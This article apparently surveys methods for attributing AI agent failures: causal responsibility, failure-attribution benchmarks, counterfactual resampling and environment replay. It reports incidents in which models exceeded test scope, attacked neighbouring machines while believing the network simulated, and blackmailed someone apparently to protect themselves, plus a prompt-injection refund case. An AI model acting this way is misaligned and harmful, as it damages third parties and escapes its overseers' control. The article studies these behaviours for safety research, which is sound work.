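Most of the debate has been about which contingencies to allow. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause. If we may suppose that Billy didn't throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, which then counts as a cause. But supposing that Suzy didn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause too, so the original definition, from 2001, adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle and a further condition that rules out his throw.

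Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a simpler rule, under which we may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Halpern also proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition, so the versions can disagree only about events that fail the but-for test.

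Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a matter of degree. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is zero if the event is not a cause. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote each has a responsibility of 1.

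To apply this to the invoice, add a third step at which the agent sends the payment without comparing it with the invoice. A comparison would have caught both mistakes. Treating the three choices as fixed facts about the run gives:

| Step | Mistake | Passes the but-for test? | Other changes needed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the old account number | No | 1 (correct step 2) | 1/2 |
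| 2 | Types the wrong amount | No | 1 (correct step 1) | 1/2 |
| 3 | Sends without comparing | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The decisive step is step 3, but a report that gave only this label would omit two real mistakes, at steps 1 and 2. Under Halpern's 2015 version, neither of those steps is a cause by itself, but the two together are, which seems a fair description of what happened. The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. Shapley values, which add up to 1, would be 1/6 for step 1, 1/6 for step 2 and 2/3 for step 3.

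In experiments described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. The model's weak point for agents is its equations, which have to state what depends on what. We know this in the invoice example because we made the example up, but in a real run somebody has to find out, usually by changing a step and running the agent again.

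### Getting a model to name the step

Rerunning is expensive, so since 2025 researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive step by reading the transcript. The first benchmark for this, *Who&When* (2025), contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles work together. Its labels identify the responsible agent and the decisive step for each of 184 runs. *CatchBench* (2026), which builds on these labels, describes them as human-verified. *Who&When* also introduced and tested three methods. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent but only 14.2% for naming the right step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

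Human labels are slow to produce, so AgenTracer automated them in two ways. For a failed run, an analyser model that knows the correct answer proposes a small repair at step 1, and the system reruns from there. If the run still fails, the analyser tries each later step in turn until a repair works. For a successful run, the pipeline corrupts a randomly chosen step and keeps the result if the run now fails. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs. Given the correct answer to the task, a small model trained on them found the right step in 42.9% of Who&When's runs from algorithm-generated systems and 20.7% of those from hand-crafted ones.

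These labels are better grounded than an annotator's opinion, but the search for a working repair stops at the first success, and a rerun can succeed by luck. If each rerun had a 5% chance of succeeding regardless of the repair, and the true decisive step was the tenth, the search would have a 37% chance of stopping too early.

*Who&When Pro*, published in 2026, uses only injected errors. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error at a chosen step, and lets the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. The correct label for each run is known because the pipeline injected the error.

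As of October 2026, the best published scores are much higher than the early ones. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds each transcript to a language model and trains a smaller network to identify the decisive step from the larger model's internal activations. It has the highest score on two of the three tests below. RAFFLES, an earlier system, has the highest score on the third, according to Naagarajan and Streif's compilation.

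| Test | Random guess | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 12.0% | 51.6% | RAFFLES |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 4.2% | 33.3% | ReCast |
| Who&When Pro, text | 25.7% | 91.4% | ReCast |

The hand-crafted systems are harder partly because their runs average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the others. For Who&When Pro, Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, scored 63.6% when it went through the transcript step by step and 33.3% when it was given the whole transcript at once.

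### Causes and things that accompany failure

A transcript records only one run, so a reader has to guess what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given step. It also contains many things that accompany failure without causing it, such as error messages, repeated attempts and apologies. In one of AgenTracer's cases, several agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. One of them fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but this became apparent only at step 11. Qwen3-8B, a small model, attributed the failure to a code error at step 6, which was more conspicuous but not the root cause.

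A method can score high on a benchmark without overcoming this difficulty. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without access to the task or any other step, so it can't detect that a step contradicts an earlier one. Given only the agents' reasoning, it still found the injected error in 100% of Who&When Pro's runs from one agent system and 95% of those from another, which supplies more than half of the benchmark's text runs.

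In the first of these systems, a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the step with the error is even easier to guess. The pipeline injects an error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step, and the recorded runs contain no reasoning after that step. Picking the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained models on these labels, and the trained models scored nearly 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the models they tested without this training lost at most 9.

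This makes ReCast's 91.4% difficult to interpret. It could reflect real skill, but a method trained on this benchmark could also reach most of that score by learning to recognize injected errors, which real incidents don't contain. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar word-based classifier tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall, but it found 65.7% of the injected errors and only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural ones.

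Naagarajan and Streif tested a cruder shortcut, which always names the last step as the cause of the failure. They tried it on failed runs from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers. On three sets of runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every other method they tested on those sets, including a GPT-4o judge that saw the whole run.

The labeling convention explains this. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and checked, after each action, whether the right changes to the database could still achieve the goal. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had a point of no return. In the other 530, the agent could still have achieved the goal when it stopped, often because it had handed the customer over to a human. The convention for these runs is to label the step where the agent gave up, which is almost always near the end.

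On failures where replay confirmed a point of no return, always choosing the best fixed position was right 44.2% of the time, and guessing at random was right 42.5% of the time. Random guessing does so well because these runs are short. With only 38 runs, the comparison shows that the shortcut loses its advantage but not which method is best without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which scores diagnoses by whether they rescue the run, likewise found that restricting a strong model to the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

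Some of the published scores are meaningful. On Who&When, always naming the last step is right only 12% of the time for the hand-crafted systems, and always naming the first step, the best fixed position for the algorithm-generated ones, is right 16% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif re-examined ten published Who&When results and found that six beat the best fixed position by more than chance would explain, one of them by 36 points. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed position, which seems clearly right and takes almost no extra work.

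Labels are open to dispute even without shortcuts. In TRAIL, a set of agent runs with human annotations, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, and the average is four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that earlier findings that language models are bad at attribution largely reflect the limits of the benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif's results support this, because much of their judge model's apparent error came from differing definitions of "decisive". When they told the model that the decisive step of an abandoned task is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

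### What reading transcripts is good for

Replaying each of 1,880 actions five times would take 9,400 continuations, some of them hours long. Replaying only five suspicious steps, five times each, would take 25. A person or a program has to pick those five steps first, and the obvious way is to read the transcript.

A model that gets the exact step wrong can still produce a useful shortlist. On one set of multi-agent runs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first only 35.7% of the time but in its top five 78.0% of the time. Those runs are short, so five random guesses would include the step perhaps 60% of the time. A shortlist should be more useful in longer runs if its accuracy holds up. There may also be room for improvement, because *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the models' internal activations contain considerably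 more information about the failing step than their answers do.

Reading can also be used on large numbers of failures. For *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, a judge model and a few human reviewers sorted 1,263 of 1,505 failures into types such as errors of perception or of intent. The judge could leave a case unassigned when there was too little evidence, a sensible option that most attribution benchmarks don't offer. Even if many individual labels are wrong, developers can use counts like these to decide where to look first.

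*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on only 100 successful runs to flag steps that depart from the normal pattern. This is 200 to 5,000 times faster than asking a language model. But when Jin and colleagues made the method choose a single step on Who&When, it was right 9.7% and 5.2% of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair because the method is meant to flag a set of steps, but it does suggest that an unusual step is often not the decisive one.

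A diagnosis can also help without being exactly right. Zhang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's explanations to failing multi-agent systems before their next attempts, and performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. This improvement is better evidence than agreement with a label because it comes from acting on the diagnosis and checking the result.

### Step, component and policy

Identifying the decisive step does not establish which component broke or whether the policy was at fault, though people often infer one of these from another.

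In the sales file example, the decisive step is step 2, when an agent fetched the wrong file. The faulty component might be that agent's model, a search tool that returned the wrong file first, or an instruction that left the date unclear. Step labels usually can't distinguish between these. Jin and colleagues, for example, allow only the model's own actions as candidates, so if a tool returns a false result, their method has to attribute the failure to a nearby action. The "agent-level" scores on Who&When don't help, because they concern only which of several cooperating agents was responsible. In Anthropic's incidents, the open network wasn't a step, but it passes the but-for test as well as anything the models did.

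The step label also doesn't show how often the model would fetch the wrong file in such situations, which could be 2% of the time or 90%. A policy can also be at fault when no step is decisive. An agent that habitually copies old account numbers and mistypes amounts will produce many overdetermined failures, in which neither mistake passes the but-for test because the other would have caused the failure anyway.

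Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility for an outcome from blame for it. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame averages responsibility over the situations a person believed possible, or ought to have. Similarly, an agent that deletes an original invoice because a normally reliable tool reported a duplicate is fully responsible for the loss but hardly to blame for it. If the tool had already made two obvious errors in that run, the agent ought to have expected a third and is much more to blame.

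## Counterfactual resampling: would the model do it again?

Counterfactual resampling measures how often a model would repeat a disputed action. Researchers return to a point in the trajectory, usually just before the action, and let the model choose again many times from the same history. If the model nearly always repeats the action, the action was typical of the policy in that situation, and if it rarely does, the original run was an unusual draw.

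### From one draw to a rate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a step in the trajectory.
2. Rebuild the context the model had at that step, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any summary left by compaction.
3. Draw $n$ continuations from the same model at the same temperature.
4. Grade each continuation for the behaviour in question.
5. Divide the number of continuations that show the behaviour, $k$, by $n$, and calculate an interval around the result.

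Resampling requires choosing how long each continuation should be. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sample only the next decision, once from the original context and once from an edited one. They argue that whole reruns are costly and hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Sampling a single decision also doesn't require a working environment, but it can't show whether a model would later notice its own mistake. Longer continuations can show this if there is a way to supply results for the model's tool calls. In Anthropic's experiments, another Claude model simulated those results.

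The interval matters because $n$ is often small. A good choice is the Wilson interval, which stays sensible when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. With $\hat p = k/n$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test. These were complete runs, so they amount to resampling from the first step. The rate is 21%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 35%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many runs.

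The $3/n$ rule for a behaviour that never appears in $n$ draws comes from finding the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty clean draws are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300.

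These intervals cover only the sampling error from one history. If researchers pool draws from several points, the draws from each point tend to resemble one another, and Anthropic notes that more samples from the same actions would add very little precision. With $m$ draws at each point and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ draws are equivalent to only about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. So 600 draws, 20 at each of 30 points, are equivalent to about 57 if the correlation is 0.5. To learn how a model behaves in general, it's better to take a few draws from many histories. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this in a study of how a model screens job applicants, generating 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and resampling only once from each sentence.

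### What a high or low rate means

A high rate rules out sampling luck as the main explanation. It usually suggests a policy failure, but the history may contain something that would mislead any sensible agent, such as a false report from a normally reliable tool. Correcting the report and resampling shows how much the false report contributed to the rate.

A low rate means that the original outcome was mostly luck, good or bad, but the rate may still be too high to accept. Suppose a model deletes the wrong account in 0.5% of continuations. If a thousand customers put it in that situation, about five will lose an account. An investigator could correctly call the first case a fluke and still conclude that the company shouldn't release the model.

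### Resampling every step

An investigator may not know which step to resample, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples every step. In its example, a customer-support agent reads a message that contains a hidden instruction to pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund caused the harm, but it followed from the decision one step earlier.

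Shah treats the run as a structural causal model, the kind Halpern and Pearl use, with random noise added. The context and a random draw determine each action, the action and the environment determine the observation, and a scoring function turns the finished run into a number between 0 and 1. An intervention replaces one part of this system and leaves the rest alone. The software offers five interventions: redrawing an action, forcing a particular action, replacing an observation, editing the history, and switching to a different model from that step on. For attribution, Shah redraws the action because this changes only the random draw. The effect of a step is the difference between the observed outcome and the average outcome after redrawing that step's action.

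The trouble is that redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Take a failed run with three steps, in which only the second choice matters and the model gets it wrong 40% of the time:

| Step redrawn | Failure rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | 40% | 60 points |
| 2 (the real mistake) | 40% | 60 points |
| 3 (irrelevant) | 100% | none |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2 because redrawing step 1 gives the model another chance at step 2. AgenTracer's search for a working repair has the same problem. To solve it, Shah picks the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero, here step 2. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last moment at which a new decision could rescue the run.

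This rule works well if the run is lost after the mistake. If every later step still has a 3% chance of saving it, the step the rule picks depends on the number of draws. With 20 draws per step, the small effects can't be distinguished from noise, but with 1,000 they all count as significant and the rule picks the last of them. Looking for the latest effect above some minimum size would probably work better.

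Redrawing one step at a time also fails when a run goes wrong only because two mistakes occur together. Shah tested such a case with a synthetic model. The published total effect was 0.91, which implies that each mistake recurs 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step should then have an effect of 0.91, because it also redraws the second, and redrawing only the second should have an effect of 0.70. These add up to 1.61, which is more than the total effect. The software therefore also estimates Shapley values, which were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and roughly zero for an irrelevant third step.

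In another synthetic model, where the mistake was in the second of three steps, the point-of-commitment rule identified the correct step. Tests like these can catch errors in the method, and most attribution tools lack them. But all the validation used synthetic models and the demonstrations used mock tools, so it's unclear how well the method finds causes in real agent runs with hundreds of steps.

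### Resampling sentences of reasoning

Resampling also works within a model's reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten hard mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling reveals little about problems that a model always or never solves. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences per solution, and drew 100 continuations at each sentence.

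Their measure compares two distributions of final answers. $A$ is the answer when the model continues after its original sentence $S$, and $A'$ is the answer when it writes a different sentence $T$ in that place:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. The condition $T \not\approx S$ removes draws in which the new sentence means roughly the same as the old one, because we can't learn from them what would happen without the old sentence.

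An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences are those in which the model makes a plan or doubts what it has done so far. This is probably because a calculation follows from the plan, so the model would have done it anyway. Similarly, the conspicuous step in the refund example carries out a decision the model made earlier.

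Models also tend to return to an idea after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer comes back, and count the attempts. They tried this on four models in a fictional scenario in which a model blackmails somebody, apparently to protect itself. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The motive the models wrote down apparently didn't drive the decision, which is another reason to be cautious about diagnosing an incident from the model's stated beliefs.

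### The research model that stopped

Anthropic's internal research model broke into another party's machine, then recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. Anthropic resampled the run from that point and let the model take up to 10 more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations, so it rarely repeated the decision that looks most reassuring in the four incidents.

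So the model stopped by luck in this run, and it rarely does so. If the company had judged the model by this run alone, it would have overestimated how often the model shows restraint. The researchers then changed the model's context, sometimes by adding prefills, which are words that researchers put at the start of the model's reasoning for it to continue.

| Change | Stopped within 10 actions |
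|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Prefill stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The two zeros suggest that the few continuations that stopped depended on signs that the company was real. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of draws. If the true stopping rate were still 5.5%, it would take about 53 draws for zero stops to be surprising at the usual 5% level.

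The prefills should be compared with the neutral one, at 14%, because inserting any text can change what a model does. The gap is still enormous. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or borrowed from other reasoning usually had little effect on a model's decisions, and that sentences the model had produced itself in the same context had much more. Their experiments raised the concern that a model might ignore foreign text, which clearly didn't happen here. But the 100% only applies to the policy once the correct conclusion is already in the model's reasoning, and doesn't show how often the model reaches that conclusion unaided.

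Anthropic also replayed the earlier stretch in which the model considered whether the internet was real. In 75% of the replays, it again concluded that it was in a simulation. This mistake was therefore typical of the policy in that situation, whereas the stop several hundred actions later was not. When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never tried to attack the targets there. But it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, and it abandoned the task only when offered a way out.

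### Would it have stopped eventually?

The 5.5% chance of stopping covers only 10 actions, and the run could have gone on for hundreds more. Anthropic points out that the model might well stop at some point if its decisions are fairly independent, but could carry on indefinitely if they are highly correlated. The company doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The difference is easy to calculate. Divide the rest of the run into windows of 10 actions. If each window brings a fresh 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within $w$ windows is

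$$1 - (1-0.055)^w$$

This probability reaches 50% after about 12 windows, or 120 actions. Suppose instead that the decisions are fully correlated, so that the model stops immediately in 5.5% of continuations and never stops in the rest. The probability then stays at 5.5% however long the run continues.

The truth may well lie in between. The middle column below shows the case where each continuation has its own stopping rate, drawn once from a beta distribution (a standard choice for unknown rates) with an average of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.2 between windows.

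| Further actions | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 49% | 28% | 5.5% |
| 410 | 90% | 43% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 53% | 5.5% |

Even a modest correlation makes a large difference, so the 5.5% is compatible with very different amounts of harm. To narrow this down, investigators could take the continuations that are still attacking after 10 actions, run them for another 10, and count how many stop. The expected share is 5.5% again if decisions are independent, zero if they are fully correlated, and 4.4% in the middle case. Telling 4.4% from 5.5% would take thousands of draws, but the gap widens over longer continuations, and by the seventh window of 10 actions the expected share in the middle case is only 2.2%.

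None of these models allows for new evidence. The edits show that the stopping rate depends on what is in the context, and 120 more actions might have revealed another company's name or nothing informative.

### What the history brings with it

The research model stopped at action 1,238, after it had been attacking neighbouring machines for more than 400 actions. Every resample from that point starts with those attacks in its context, and Anthropic acknowledges that bad behaviour in resamples may partly be the model continuing what it had already been doing. The 5.5% rate applies to a model with this history, and one that saw a real company's name early in a run might behave quite differently.

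Macar and colleagues found evidence that a history can carry a bias of this kind. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and drew 100 continuations. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing it.

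In an incident review, a high rate late in a run may be due to a much earlier decision. The rate at one point also doesn't show how often runs get there. If one run in a hundred reached a situation like this and 90% of those continued the attack, 0.9% of all runs would do so. Reviewers need the 90% to judge how the model behaves under those conditions and the 0.9% to estimate how often to expect trouble. Resampling from several points, including the start, shows more than resampling only from the worst moment.

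People want to know whether a newer model would have done better. Anthropic gave several models the histories from three of the incidents, cut off at points just before a harmful step, and sampled one turn from each. The table gives the approximate share of samples in which the model did not take that step.

| History | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
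| Internal research model, about to attack neighbouring machines | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 looks much better on all three, and Opus 5 does on two. But part of the gap comes from selection, since investigators picked these histories because the original model went wrong there. The other models are also continuing a record of actions they might never have taken. A model might stop because the record is unusual for it, or continue because the record appears to be its own work. The effect doesn't seem to run in one direction. At the later point where the research model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, Mythos 5 stopped less than 1% of the time, and none of the other models outside the incident ever stopped.

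Runs that start from the beginning don't reuse the history of an earlier run. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The order agrees with most of the replays, but the absolute rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute also built simulated versions of its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in these too, which makes it hard to attribute the original incident to an unlucky sample.

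Graders are a further source of error, especially for low rates. Most of these experiments use a language model to decide whether a continuation counts as stopping or attacking. Suppose such a grader correctly recognises 95% of real stops but also reports a stop in 3% of continuations that carry on. An observed rate of 5.5% would then correspond to a true rate of

$$\frac{0.055 - 0.03}{0.95 - 0.03} \approx 2.7\%$$

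so half of the apparent stops would be grading errors. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, which seems right. If the grader makes the same errors in both conditions, they shrink the difference a little but can't reverse it. The argument fails if an edit also affects the grader, for example because reasoning that mentions a simulation makes an attack look harmless.

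### A fresh draw or the same dice

Resampling shows what the model tends to do from a certain point. A victim may instead want to know whether this particular run would have gone differently if the prompt had been clearer. In Judea Pearl's terminology, resampling is an intervention, because it changes something and observes new outcomes. A counterfactual changes something about one past event while keeping everything else as it was, including the luck. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often use "intervention" and "counterfactual" loosely, and by the paper's standard "counterfactual resampling" is a misnomer.

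Keeping the luck the same is possible because a language model's randomness can be separated from its probabilities. For each candidate token $v$, the sampler draws a random number $u_v$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_v$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,\{\log p_v + u_v\}$$

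This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To get a counterfactual, one edits the context, recomputes the model's probabilities, and reuses the original random numbers.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a model that has named blue as its favourite colour because it is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and draw new random numbers, the model might thank the user for asking, but if we reuse the old ones, it mentions the colour of lavender. Reusing the random seed isn't enough, because an edit can change the number of tokens and misalign the random numbers, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token. If nobody stored it, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues can work backwards from the finished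 text to random numbers that would have produced it, although many different sets would fit.

A more basic difficulty is that data can't establish which counterfactual is correct. For example, the neutral prefill raised the rate of stopping the attack from 5.5% to 14%. If we treat stopping as a single choice, between 9.0% and 14.8% of the runs that originally carried on would have stopped with this edit. The share is 9.0% if every run that originally stopped still stops, because the other 8.5 points must then come from the 94.5% that carried on. It is higher if the edit also turns some of the original stops into attacks, and reaches 14.8% if it turns all of them. Experiments with fresh draws would give the same stopping rates in every case.

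Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, therefore assume what they call counterfactual stability: an outcome can change only if the edit makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that happened. Gumbel sampling satisfies this assumption and gives 9.0% in the example. The assumption seems reasonable for one choice, but it is still an assumption, and a long run contains thousands of choices.

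Sharing the random numbers also makes comparisons far more precise, because the same luck affects both sides and cancels out. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares pairs of replays to measure how much an agent's firefighting helped. When the replays in a pair had independent random fires instead of the same one, the variance was 934 times larger, and in nearly half of the samples the firefighting wrongly appeared to have done harm.

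*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) examines what would have happened if the operator of a mobile network had given an agent different instructions. The agent's random numbers are known, but the network's must be inferred with a simulator. The method's average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the full system again with the new instructions.

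That agent makes only one set of decisions and then writes a report. When an agent takes many steps, the two runs drift apart, and the shared random numbers no longer apply to comparable choices. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows how quickly this happens to a web-browsing agent. After the researchers removed the option the agent had originally chosen, the edited and original runs picked the same action at the next step only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words.

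## Environment replay: can the same situation be restored?

In environment replay, researchers restore the environment to its state at an earlier step so that the run can continue from there. They need this to see what follows from a resampled decision, because the environment has to respond to it. Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive deletes some old drafts at step 12 and the wrong invoice at step 40. To test whether it would delete the invoice again, and whether it would then notice the mistake, researchers have to put the invoice back but leave the drafts deleted, because that is how the drive looked just before step 40.

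An agent that only produced text could easily be returned to an earlier state by cutting off the end of its transcript. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that this no longer works once an agent deletes files or installs software, because cutting the transcript leaves those changes on the disk.

### Four ways to supply a world

The most direct way to restore a situation is from a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment. It must include both files and the memory of running programs, because restoring only one can leave them mismatched. For example, a program may remember file contents that are no longer on the disk. DeltaBox saves only the changes between steps and restores both parts together in 1.86 milliseconds on average. *Belayer* (2026) lists state in external systems as a further component but doesn't try to restore it. A sandbox avoids the need to restore this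 state by preventing the agent from changing it. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote state, which presumably works only if the remote system can be rolled back.

Researchers can also restore a situation by re-executing the agent's recorded actions from the beginning, without the model, but this is slower. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a restore that copied the files, restarted the agent and repeated its actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating the actions. The method also assumes that the same actions have the same effects every time, so researchers need to check the results as well as the commands. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) finds this gap in TRACE, a data set in which an agent's environment was rebuilt at 590 points. TRACE checks that two continuations start from the same list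 of commands, but not that the commands led to the same state.

Another option is to store every response from the model and the tools during the original run and play them back. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SymTrace. When the agent software is restarted, SymTrace checks that each request matches the recorded one and returns the stored response. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. From a chosen step onwards, the model and the tools are live again. However, a stored response changes nothing outside the agent. If the recorded answer at step 12 was "drafts deleted", the agent will proceed as if the drafts are gone, but they will still be on the drive unless somebody has separately restored the drive to the right state.

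Finally, a second language model can make up the tool results, as in Anthropic's resampling experiments. This works even when the original environment is gone or would be dangerous to reuse, but the simulated results can be convincing even when they are wrong. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent may complete a task in a simulator even if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, starting each comparison from the same state. A baseline simulator gave generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. A more careful simulator, written in code, roughly tripled the similarity to the real responses. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks simulating models step by step against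 a program's answers, and criticises two earlier simulation projects for not measuring fidelity.

Fidelity is especially important for the cyber incidents because the models in those runs were looking for signs that their environment was fake. A vague error message could be one.

### The same events or the same odds

A restored environment can match the original in two different ways. Let $x$ be the state of the original environment at some step and $\hat{x}$ the restored one. The observations $O$ that the agent receives depend on the state, on the agent's actions $a$ and on the environment's random numbers $u$. Exact replay means that the same actions and the same random numbers give identical observations:

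$$O(\hat{x}, a, u) = O(x, a, u)$$

Distributional equality means only that every possible series of observations $o$ has the same probability, where $U$ stands for fresh random numbers:

$$P\big(O(\hat{x}, a, U) = o\big) = P\big(O(x, a, U) = o\big)$$

Suppose the drive's search tool fails at random on one call in ten. Exact replay makes the same calls fail as in the original run, while distributional equality keeps only the failure rate the same, so different calls may fail.

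Estimating a rate, such as how often a model would stop an attack from a given point, requires only that the restored environment have the same distribution of outcomes as the original and that there be enough continuations, but a claim about one particular run requires exact replay. For example, to show that the agent would have found the right invoice if the instruction had been clearer and the search tool had failed exactly when it did, an analyst has to reproduce those failures. Otherwise the edited run may succeed because the tool failed at a point where it did no harm.

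Exact replay isn't always preferable, though. If investigators fix the environment's random numbers and resample the model's actions, they learn how often the model fails under that one pattern of tool faults. This failure rate, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E]$, still depends on environmental luck. To average over that luck too, they need fresh random numbers for the environment in each continuation.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents by branching off from earlier states. They define a sandbox as usable if any fixed series of actions has the same distribution of results after a restore as before it. They reran each training task three times to check that its results were consistent. This catches badly unstable tasks, but a task that gives a different result one time in ten would still give the same result in all three reruns about 73% of the time.

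### Identical copies of the wrong situation

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots give exact replay. They took 24 mid-task states from AgentCE-Bench, an agent benchmark whose tools can fail at random, and set the failure rate to 5% or 20%. A fixed script with the right answers, not a model, chose the actions and repeated any call that failed. Every restored copy was byte-for-byte identical to its snapshot.

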